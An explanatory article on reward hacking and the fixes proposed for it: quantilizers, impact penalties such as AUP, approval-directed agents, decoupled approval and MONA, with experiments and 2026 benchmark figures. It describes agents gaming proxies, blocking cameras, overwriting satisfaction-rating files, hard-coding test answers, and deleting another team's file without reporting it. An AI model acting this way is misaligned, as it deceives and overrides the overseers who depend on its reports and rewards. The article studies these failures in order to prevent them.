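# Proposed fixes for reward hacking: quantilizers, impact penalties, approval and adversarial reward models

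## What problem were these fixes proposed to solve?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores high on the reward its designers gave it without doing what they wanted. Some researchers call it specification gaming. The problem arises mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Since 2014, researchers have proposed several kinds of remedy: agents that optimize less hard, penalties on side effects, reward based on an overseer's approval, and learned rewards with various defenses against exploitation.

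### Reward as a stand-in for what the designer wants

In reinforcement learning, the system that learns is called the agent. It may be a robot, a program that plays a game or a language model that writes code. At each step the agent observes part of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It chooses actions by a rule called its policy. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, and the total reward tends to rise over many rounds. Because nobody tells the agent how to do the task, it can find solutions that no one had thought of, including some that no one wanted.

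*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gave the field its standard example of reward hacking, a fictional robot that cleans offices. Its designers want a clean office, and a direct measure of that would be the true reward. They don't have one, so they train the robot on a proxy reward, an imperfect measure, by rewarding it when its camera shows no mess. The robot can earn this reward by cleaning, but also by blocking its camera or covering the mess with something it cannot see through. Rewarding it for each mess it cleans up does not help much, because it can then make messes in order to clean them.

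Designers reward what they can measure because the true reward, though it can be written down in principle, is often too complicated to use in practice. Amodei and colleagues noted the mathematical result that, even when an agent sees only part of its environment, some reward function defined on its actions and observations is equivalent to the true objective. But that function often involves complicated dependencies over long stretches of time.

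### Exploiting a reward and tampering with it

Within months, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a real case, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it still scored an average of 20 percent more than human players.

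The game's score counter worked as programmed, and the agent exploited a badly specified reward. In reward tampering, the agent instead interferes with the process that produces or transmits the reward. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that even something as abstract as a board game score exists in some sensor or set of transistors, and that an agent with enough access to that hardware could alter it and assign itself any score. This is usually called wireheading. They considered it a particularly difficult form of reward hacking to avoid, and particularly worrying when a human supplies the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

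The two failures are sometimes hard to tell apart. A robot that closes its eyes changes what reaches its reward function, but the function still computes what the designer wrote, which is full reward when no mess is in view. If the robot rewired the circuit that turns camera images into a score, that would be tampering. The difference affects which remedy will work. A designer can stop the robot from closing its eyes with a better reward function, perhaps one that also rewards keeping the camera on, but rewriting the function doesn't help once the agent controls the device that computes it.

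### Goodhart's law and the other general causes

Amodei and colleagues argued that these failures are more than separate design mistakes with separate fixes, because the same few causes keep producing wrong rewards across very different systems. Two of these causes are partial observation and the physical embedding of the reward. A third is complexity, since the more complicated an agent and its available strategies are, the more likely it is that some bug gives the agent a way to get the reward. A fourth is that some rewards refer to abstract concepts. These usually have to be learned by a neural network, and researchers know how to construct inputs that fool neural networks.

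The most important cause for the rest of this subject is Goodhart's law, the idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target. Suppose a designer notices that a cleaning robot ordinarily uses more bleach when it cleans more of the office, and decides to reward bleach use. The robot may then use more bleach than it needs, or pour it down the drain.

Suppose a robot is rewarded for using bleach, and that it normally uses one liter to clean ten rooms and two liters to clean twenty. Across all such policies, bleach use correlates perfectly with cleanliness. Emptying fifty liters into the sink lies outside the range in which the designer observed that correlation, and it earns more reward than any policy that cleans. A weak search for high reward would probably miss this policy and a strong one would probably find it, so the same proxy can work well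 with a weak learner and fail with a strong one.

Feedback loops are a special case. Amodei and colleagues described a system that shows popular advertisements in larger type, which draws more clicks. A briefly popular advertisement can then become permanently dominant, and the click count no longer measures which advertisements are useful.

### Ten proposals from 2016

Amodei and colleagues listed ten approaches to preventing reward hacking. They called the approaches preliminary and said they had not fully worked out their ideas on wrong objectives in general. They described most of the ten in one paragraph each, without an experiment.

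| Proposal | Idea |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reward functions | Make the reward an agent in its own right, which searches for behavior that scores high but that a human would label as bad |
| Model lookahead | Base reward on the future states the agent plans for, so that planning to overwrite the reward already costs it something |
| Adversarial blinding | Keep the agent from learning how its reward arises |
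| Careful engineering | Verify and test the system's code, and isolate the agent from its reward signal |
| Reward capping | Set a maximum on the reward |
| Counterexample resistance | Harden the learned parts of the reward against inputs that fool neural networks |
| Multiple rewards | Combine several rewards, for example by taking their average or minimum |
| Reward pretraining | Learn the reward function in advance and then freeze it, out of the agent's reach |
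| Variable indifference | Have the agent optimize some variables and leave others alone, such as the reward function itself |
| Trip wires | Plant a weakness on purpose, watch it, and stop the agent if it takes the bait |

The listed fixes address different problems. Lookahead, blinding and pretraining mainly address tampering, while capping and multiple rewards address badly specified rewards. Trip wires alert the designer that something is wrong but don't prevent it. A capable enough agent might recognize the trap, avoid it and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

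Capping the reward shows how narrow some of these fixes are. A cap removes the incentive for strategies with a small chance of an enormous payoff. But the robot that closes its eyes gets only the ordinary reward for an office without visible mess. Actually cleaning the office earns the same reward, so any cap low enough to withhold it from the robot that closes its eyes would also withhold it from one that cleans. Similarly, if OpenAI's researchers had capped the boat race score at the best result a boat can get by finishing the course, circling in the lagoon would still have scored as much as finishing, though no more.

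Amodei and colleagues also pointed out weaknesses in other entries. Using several rewards helps only if the same bad behavior does not score well on all of them at once. A frozen reward function is safe from the agent's influence, but it cannot be updated to correct its mistakes. The adversarial reward function, probably the most ambitious idea on the list, needs a checker that is in some sense more powerful than the agent it checks. Later researchers built versions of the adversarial and multiple-reward ideas for language models, where the reward is a neural network trained on human preferences. They also added the KL penalty, which discourages straying too far from a reference model and has no entry of its own among the ten.

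### How separate ideas came under one name

Quantilizers, impact penalties and approval are also missing from the table, although people now discuss all three as answers to reward hacking. Two of them are older than the list, and the three were not all meant to solve the same problem.

In 2014 Paul Christiano, who later coauthored *Concrete Problems*, proposed the first of these fixes, approval-directed agents. These agents choose the action that an overseer would rate most highly. In November 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposed quantilizers. A quantilizer picks at random from the better-scoring part of a trusted range of actions instead of always taking the single best one. *New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, motivates the idea with examples of two slightly different problems.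 In one, a system meant to make money on the stock market causes a crash because its goal does not penalize crashes. In the other, a system meant to cure cancer lowers the cancer rate by raising the rate of some other fatal disease.

These are different problems under the classification in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016). The cancer example is reward hacking, because the measure improves in a way that defeats its purpose. The market crash is a negative side effect, which the paper covers in a separate section with its own list of remedies. The paper's example is a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. It still gets the box where the designer wanted it, but the reward has no term for the vase. An impact regularizer addresses this problem by penalizing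 changes to the environment, which should make the robot go around the vase without anyone having to list vases, sockets and walls one by one.

The difference between side effects and reward hacking matters when judging the fixes. Even a perfect impact penalty would not necessarily stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing a mess, because doing so disturbs almost nothing in the office. But all the fixes are meant for a designer whose objective is wrong somewhere, who doesn't know where, and who wants to limit the damage, which explains why they are grouped together. Amodei and colleagues put side effects and reward hacking under one broader heading, the wrong objective function, where the result can be harmful even with perfect learning and unlimited data. They put human evaluation under a third problem, scalable oversight, which is how to supervise a system when careful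 judgment takes too much time or money to give often. They noted, though, that easier substitutes for that judgment make both side effects and reward hacking worse.

### Reward hacking in 2026

Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. They wrote that in the simple systems of their day, it might not occur at all, or developers could correct it without much harm. Ten years later, the agents are language models that write software and run commands, and the proxy is often a set of automated tests. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes agents that write the expected answers directly into their code or attack the tests themselves, sometimes after being told not to. It also cites Thaman's finding that in 72% of reward hacking episodes, the model's written reasoning contains an explicit rationale for the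 exploit.

How often models cheat depends heavily on the setting. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The institute counted any out-of-scope or prohibited action in pursuit of the goal as cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When the instructions made passing the visible tests sufficient for acceptance, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat get accepted, 94% cheated.

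The widest comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on December 1, 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end of the ranking, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch.

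Small differences in this ranking mean little. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times, and that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the ranking is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

According to Faisal, the benchmark's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. In 2016 this would have been called a side effect, but the tracker counts it as reward hacking, in the same percentage as an attack on the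 scorer.

The benchmark tests finished models, so we can't tell from the percentages alone why one is 0.8% and another is 62.8%, or whether any of the fixes from the past decade contributed to the difference.

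## Can an agent be made safer by optimizing less or changing less?

Quantilizers and impact regularizers both leave the flawed proxy reward in place. A quantilizer limits how hard the agent optimizes that reward, and an impact regularizer penalizes the changes the agent makes while pursuing it.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

Jessica Taylor's method starts from a base distribution of actions that the designer trusts. It might contain the actions a person could take in the agent's place, weighted by how often people take them. The agent ranks these actions by proxy reward, discards all but the top fraction q, and picks one of the rest at random, keeping their relative weights. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%. With q = 1 the agent imitates the base distribution, and as q shrinks toward zero it becomes a maximizer that considers only the actions in that distribution.

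The guarantee takes a little arithmetic. The remaining actions had a total probability of q, so the agent must divide each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. No action can become more than 1/q times likelier than it was in the base distribution. Now let the hidden cost of an action be the amount by which its proxy reward overstates its true reward. The average hidden cost is each action's probability times its cost, added up. If no cost is negative, multiplying every probability by at most 1/q multiplies the total by at most 1/q:

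average hidden cost of a q-quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average hidden cost of the base distribution

A 0.1-quantilizer thus does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as the distribution it draws from, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilizing is optimal among the strategies that keep harm this low. The designer only has to trust that actions from the base distribution do little harm on average. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely fine, but a hard enough search for the best apple might turn up only bad ones.

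Suppose an agent has to make money on the stock market, and its base distribution holds 10,000 equally likely plans. One of them crashes the market and also makes the most money.

| How the agent chooses | Chance that it crashes the market |
|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 1 in 10,000 |
| q = 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| q = 0.01 | 1 in 100 |
| q = 0.0001 | Certain |
| Maximization | Certain |

At q = 0.0001, the top fraction is a single plan. The bound then allows a probability of 1, so it rules nothing out.

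The formula holds only if no hidden cost is negative, a condition that is easy to overlook. Suppose the base distribution consists of two equally likely actions, one with a hidden harm of 1,000 and one with a hidden benefit of 1,000, so the average hidden cost is zero. If the harmful action has the higher proxy reward, a 0.5-quantilizer always takes it and loses 1,000, even though the formula would give a maximum expected loss of zero.

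### Long tasks and unsafe base distributions

The 1/q bound applies to a single choice, but most agents make many. If an agent quantilizes each step separately, the factors multiply, so a particular sequence of T actions can become up to (1/q)^T times more likely. Suppose a disaster requires four unusual steps in a row, and a person would take each one 1% of the time. People would cause the disaster once in 100 million tries, while an agent that applies q = 0.01 at every step could cause it every time.

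The designer can avoid this by having the agent quantilize once, over complete plans. That restores the factor of 1/q, but it requires a trusted distribution over complete plans, which is harder to obtain. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to tasks with many steps and a limited number of possible situations, under an assumption about how the harms at different steps relate. Its algorithm runs in polynomial time, so quantilizing in such tasks is not fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimization.

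A safe base distribution is probably harder to get. Nobody knows how to write one by hand, so the obvious substitute is a language model trained on human text. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn considers asking such a model to answer as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. But the model might imitate someone who only believes they are good.

The distribution also has to be safe when restricted to useful actions. If 99% of its actions do nothing useful, the designer will reject those and draw again. A harmful but effective action that made up 1 in 10,000 of the original draws then makes up 1 in 100 of the remaining ones, before any quantilizing.

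### When imitating or maximizing has the better guarantee

In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) worked out when quantilizing is the right choice. Carey treats the true reward as the proxy reward plus an implicit reward that the designer left out. The demonstrations that make up the base distribution lose at most a known amount of implicit reward on average. The strategy with the best guarantee then depends on the direction in which the proxy can be wrong.

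Quantilizing has the best guarantee when actions can be far worse than the proxy suggests but only a limited amount better. A maximizer can then lose without limit, because the one action it picks might have all the hidden harm. Agents that maximize a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations have the same problem, because when there are very many possible actions, they can still settle on a single one, however bad it is.

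If hidden losses have a limit and hidden benefits don't, either maximizing the proxy reward or imitating the demonstrations gives the best guarantee, and a quantilizer with q between 0 and 1 never does. Suppose the highest proxy reward of any action is 50, and the demonstrations have an average proxy reward of 30 and an average hidden loss of at most 1. If the limit on hidden loss is 10, a maximizer is guaranteed at least 40 and an imitator at least 29 on average, so maximizing is better. If the limit is 100, the maximizer's guarantee falls to −50 and imitation is better.

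When losses and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation guarantees anything. This case arguably includes agents that act in the open world, because their actions can have large good or bad effects that nobody thought to score.

### Carey's three tasks

Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks, with five random seeds each. In Mountain Car, a car between two hills should reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay up and move forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward at the ankle. In Video Pinball, the proxy is the game's score, and the true reward subtracts points for time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers. To build a quantilizer, Carey trained a neural network to imitate only the top-scoring fraction of recorded human attempts.

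Ordinary reinforcement learning agents got a high proxy reward and a low true reward on all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball where it would bounce indefinitely. The quantilizers got more true reward than these agents on every task.

The quantilizers did much less well against plain imitation. Only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat a network that imitated all the human attempts. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The Video Pinball result is awkward for the theory, because that was the only one of the three tasks its guarantee covered.

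Carey points out that the theorems apply to an exact quantilizer, while the experiments used networks that learned an approximation from samples. Hopper had 3,835 recorded attempts, but Video Pinball had only 380, and the top 1% of 380 is about four games. On these tasks, imitating people was safer than maximizing a bad proxy, but the extra selection that distinguishes a quantilizer from an imitator clearly helped on only one of them.

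### Whether quantilizers stay useful for harder tasks

Jermyn argues that a quantilizer cannot become much more powerful without becoming more dangerous at the same rate. A model that imitates a good person is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Both outcomes are rare in the base distribution, and lowering q makes both more likely. The rare outputs might even include a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant human biologist.

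The method also takes a lot of computation. To find an action in the top fraction q, an agent has to draw about 1/q samples, which provides only log2(1/q) bits of selection, where each bit halves the set of options. It therefore needs about 1,000 samples for 10 bits (q = 0.001) and about a million for 20 bits (q = 0.000001). Jermyn suspects that developers would do better to use the computing power for a bigger model. Best-of-n is a related method used in practice, in which a language model produces n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that best-of-n is vulnerable to reward hacking when the reward is accurate only on typical answers.

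A commenter replied that Jermyn was making the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the underlying model. They are meant for tasks where the base distribution really is safe and a little selection is enough. The commenter worried more about unsafe base distributions than about the selection, and suggested that developers could avoid repeated sampling by training a second model on the selected outputs. This reply seems right about what the guarantee covers. But it limits quantilizers to tasks only slightly beyond what people already do, and nobody expects a dangerous maximizer on those tasks.

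Another commenter proposed gradually improving the base distribution by training the model on its own good outputs. Jermyn found this only somewhat reassuring, because there might be a continuous path from an average person to a very dangerous model.

Prompting a language model may already amount to strong selection. In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey suggested treating models like GPT-3 as quantilizers whose q equals the likelihood that a human would write the given prompt. For an unusual prompt, q is tiny, so the guarantee is very weak.

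Demski and Garrabrant also argue that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or creates another agent. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer may avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. But it may not be bizarre if the distribution comes from software engineers, who train optimizers as part of their job. The usual bound still applies, so if engineers would hand the task to an unrestrained maximizer one time in 1,000, a 0.1-quantilizer would do so at most one time in 100.

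### What the theorems on power-seeking show

Some readers take the theorems in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) to mean that quantilizers seek power much as maximizers do. The paper studies retargetable decision procedures, roughly those whose choice a designer can redirect by swapping the values of different outcomes. Its simplest example is a game of Pac-Man with three possible endings: a ghost kills him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. A maximizer stays alive under four of them because staying alive leaves more endings open.

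Turner and Tadepalli prove that quantilizers and agents that accept any option above a threshold also have this tendency, so it does not depend on maximizing. If the outcomes that require staying alive contain n copies of those that don't, then at least n times as many ways of assigning value to outcomes lead the agent to stay alive as to die.

For quantilizers, though, the proof assumes a uniform base distribution, in which every available outcome is equally likely. In the Pac-Man example, that distribution gives staying alive a probability of two thirds before the agent has ranked anything. A trusted base distribution, by contrast, is meant to give dangerous actions very little probability. If people in the agent's position would seize control one time in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most one time in 100,000, whatever its reward function is. The theorem is good evidence that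 weaker optimization does not protect by itself and that the protection has to come from the base distribution. The theorem also counts possible value assignments without estimating which ones designers will use.

### Choosing a baseline for an impact penalty

An impact regularizer needs no distribution of trusted actions. It subtracts a charge for changing the environment:

penalized reward = proxy reward − λ × impact

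The number λ sets how heavily the agent is penalized for impact, which is the difference between what the agent brings about and some baseline. If λ is too low, the agent behaves as it would without the penalty, and if λ is too high, the agent does nothing. Choosing the baseline causes more problems than choosing λ.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. But the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. When people carry coffee cups into an office, the office no longer matches its starting state, so a robot penalized for the difference has a reason to carry the cups back out or lock the door.

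Designers can instead compare the world with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The robot can then ignore the coffee cups, but it may undo its own good work. Suppose its task is to rescue a vase before it falls off the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so after collecting its reward for the rescue, the robot can reduce its penalty by breaking the vase. Comparing each action only with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but it can miss delayed effects of earlier actions. Doing nothing is also sometimes dangerous, for instance when the agent is driving a car or carrying a heavy box.

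For such cases, the baseline can be a policy the designer knows is safe, such as slowing down and pulling over. Someone has to supply that policy for every situation the agent might meet, which is similar to the quantilizer's problem of finding a trusted base distribution. The penalty also applies to every departure from the policy, including improvements.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation

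The designer also has to decide how to measure the difference from the baseline. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalizes the agent for making states harder to reach than they would have been under the baseline. The agent gets a large penalty for breaking a vase, because no later action can bring back any state with an intact vase, and a very small one for moving it to another shelf.

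Attainable utility preservation (AUP) instead measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) motivates it with a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward. The designers can correct the reward immediately, but the equipment stays broken. The hope is that a robot that preserves its ability to achieve many other goals will also preserve its ability to achieve the right one.

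The designer picks a set of auxiliary rewards and calculates how much of each the agent could collect after taking an action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, divided by the total the agent could collect after doing nothing. Suppose one auxiliary reward depends on the vase and another on reaching the kitchen, and that after doing nothing the agent could collect 10 and 8. Driving through the vase leaves 0 and 8, so the penalty is 10/18, or about 0.56. If the direct route earns 1 point, the detour earns 0.9 with almost no penalty, and λ is 1, then the direct route scores about 0.44 after the penalty and the agent takes the detour. Because the differences are absolute, the method also penalizes the agent for gaining abilities, which is meant to discourage it from accumulating power.

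According to Turner, AUP produced cautious and effective behavior in small grid worlds, even with random auxiliary rewards. It also worked in SafeLife, a set of more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life. It added little overhead there and did not reduce performance on the intended task, but both SafeLife and the grid worlds are simulations with clear rules.

David Lindner and colleagues reviewed impact regularizers in 2021 and found unsolved problems in choosing the baseline, the measure of impact and the strength of the penalty. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) add that AUP requires the designer to compute the best achievable result for every auxiliary reward. AUP also gives no principled way to choose λ and no guarantee about how often the agent will do harm.

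### Tests on language-model agents

Language models can cause side effects, as the small agents of the 2010s did. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of test environments from 2017. In one of them, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, a box blocks the way and the agent can push it into a corner where it gets stuck. A hidden reward subtracts points for this. All four models scored between 6 and 10 points lower on the hidden reward than on the visible one, where the maximum was about 45. The prompts did not explain the goal, and Çağatan and Zhao did not try an impact penalty, so the result does not show whether one would help.

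Overman and Bayati tested a penalty modeled on AUP. They replaced its auxiliary rewards with scores from weaker overseer models, and penalized the agent for choosing options whose scores differ from those of a safe baseline option. In their method, λ rises after a violation and falls otherwise, so the rate of violations settles near a target that the user sets.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text adventure with ethical choices, while five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options for harm, dishonesty and similar faults. Without a penalty, the agent's violation rate was 21.5% and its average reward was 54.0. With a target violation rate of 15%, violations fell to 12.7% and the reward stayed about the same, at 55.5. With a target of 5%, violations fell to 6.2% but the reward dropped to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 that an agent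 gets by always choosing the safest option. In a second experiment, on real software problems, the method also kept the share of deliberately sabotaged code near its targets, though the agent solved fewer problems.

This is encouraging for AUP's way of combining many scores into one penalty, but it is weaker evidence for penalizing impact itself, because the overseers judged whether an action was ethical rather than how much it changed the game. The baseline was the option with the fewest ethical violations, so something had to identify violations before the penalty could work. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling a long-run average is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

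Some recent safeguards use a simpler form of the same idea. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes POLAR, a 2026 guard that blocks an agent's actions when they are hard to reverse. It also describes labels in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. These labels mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but they are only advisory.

### Why low impact does not prevent reward hacking

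An impact penalty can even give the cleaning robot a reason to close its eyes instead of cleaning, because cleaning uses up supplies and moves furniture. Suppose each action earns 10 points before the penalty, with cleaning having an impact of 4 and closing its eyes an impact of 1. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, cleaning is worth 6 points and closing its eyes 9. With λ = 2, cleaning is worth 2 and closing its eyes 8.

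A coding agent can face the same choice. Hard-coding the expected answer may take one line, while a real repair may touch a dozen files. An impact penalty might stop the agent from deleting another team's data along the way, but it gives it no reason to prefer the repair.

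## Does rewarding approval instead of outcomes remove the incentive to cheat?

Approval-based methods change the reward itself, unlike quantilizers and impact penalties. An overseer judges how good each action is, taking its long-term consequences into account, and the agent learns from that judgment instead of from the outcome.

### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano's approval-directed agent takes the action it predicts its overseer would rate highest after thinking about it at length. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an early action more likely when it leads to reward later, but here the overseer has to anticipate an action's later effects when rating it. Someone rating the CoastRunners boat move by move would probably not have approved of circling in the lagoon, however many points it earned.

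The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose an agent thinks that a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that its overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. If the overseer would instead rate driving onto a collapsing bridge −1,000, the expected rating falls to about −9 and the agent takes another route.

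Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage in this scheme. An overseer who rates carelessly gets a careless agent, whereas an agent with the wrong long-term goal has a reason to hide the error. However, the approval-directed agent acts only on what its overseer can recognize as good. An approval-directed chess program, for example, makes the moves its overseer thinks are strong, even if it could find better ones. He hoped to start with simple agents and human overseers and then improve both together.

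### How decoupled approval works

Approval ratings still reach the agent through some physical channel, so reward tampering remains possible. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah of DeepMind describes a personal assistant that learns from a file of its user's satisfaction ratings. If the assistant overwrites the file with perfect scores, the next update rewards it for doing so. The user could prevent this by judging every action in advance, but that would take far too much time.

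Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed a method that gets a similar benefit without advance permission. Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws another action from the same policy, called the query, and asks the overseer about it.
3. The overseer rates the query. The agent receives this rating along with any distortion that its own action has caused.
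4. Training makes the query more or less likely in future, depending on the rating. The action the agent carried out gets no credit for it.

Suppose the agent can either work, which deserves an approval of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the feedback. An ordinary agent gets feedback on the action it has just taken. It receives 1 for working and 10 for pressing the button, so it learns to press it. Now suppose a decoupled agent presses the button half the time.

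| Action taken | Feedback on the query "work" | Feedback on the query "press the button" |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Press the button | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

Pressing the button raises both averages by 5, so working still averages 1 more, and that lead stays the same however often the agent presses. Uesato and colleagues proved that with policy gradients, a standard training method, the average update equals the one honest feedback would produce. Single updates can still be misleading, because the agent has to detect a difference of 1 in feedback that jumps by 10.

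With Q-learning, another standard method, drawing the two actions separately is not enough. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. While that action is the button, the agent both presses the button and queries its value more often, so over training, queries about the button tend to coincide with inflated feedback. Uesato and colleagues corrected for this by making updates larger for queries the agent rarely makes. They ran each version 100 times on a problem like the one above. The agent favored the right action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs with the correction, in 15 runs without it, and in none when it queried only the action it had taken.

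### What the method assumes about tampering

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every query. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails if an action can raise the feedback specifically for questions about itself. Suppose the button adds 10 only to ratings of pressing the button. If the agent presses it half the time, working averages 1 and pressing the button averages 5, so the agent learns to press it. If the agent presses it less than 10% of the time, pressing averages below 1 and working has the higher average. Uesato and colleagues suspected that their method would often still work in such cases if the dangerous actions were rare enough, but did not prove it.

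The overseer's ratings also have to be accurate, but Shah points out that the user of the personal assistant doesn't have to recognize that overwriting the file is tampering, only that it does nothing to help. However, the overseer has to judge actions that the agent never carries out, without seeing their results.

Decoupling keeps training from reinforcing tampering, but it does not stop an agent from tampering the first time. This works in a simulation that resets after every episode, but not when a single exploratory action could permanently rewrite the code that computes the agent's reward. Shah suggests that removing the incentive might help more with future systems that reason about an action before trying it.

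### The Unlock Door experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The distance between paired blocks in the room encodes the agent's feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing the blocks. The table gives the share of episodes with tampering and the average true reward per episode.

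| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent cannot tamper with | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval had the same rate. Penalizing detected tampering did not help. A standard agent trained with that penalty tampered in 84% of episodes.

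Most of the improvement came before decoupling. Tampering fell from 78% to 18% with myopic optimization, which both approval agents used and in which training judges each action only by its immediate feedback. The ordinary approval agent tampered when it came across the blocks while collecting apples, but it did not seek them out. On another task, in which the overseer also disapproved of tampering, ordinary approval agents tampered in only 1% of episodes, so decoupling could improve almost nothing.

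Each figure is an average over only two random seeds, though both gave similar results for the approval agents. A bigger limitation is that the overseer was a neural network that had learned the task with access to the true reward. The experiment is good evidence that decoupling removes the incentive to tamper when approval is accurate, but people may not be able to provide approval that accurate.

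### MONA and multi-step reward hacking

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed the myopic part of this approach in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. These hacks are often harder to catch than single-step ones, in which one bad action is enough, because early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones.

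The two kinds of training look for actions that maximize different sums:

ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this action + expected rewards for later actions

MONA: reward for this action + overseer's forecast of how useful it will be

In Camera Dropbox, one of the three test settings, an agent on a small grid earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole. Its designers want it to push in only one, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for 2 points. Ordinary training gives the blocking move credit for the points that follow. Under MONA, the move earns no immediate reward, and an overseer who sees no use for it gives it low approval, even if they don't know the trick exists.

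The agent learned to block the camera under ordinary training but not under MONA. MONA also stopped the cheating in a neural network that already cheated every time. Farquhar and colleagues then tried training with a longer horizon, meaning that it looked several steps ahead. Longer horizons generally made the agent better at the task but also more likely to cheat. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good results without cheating.

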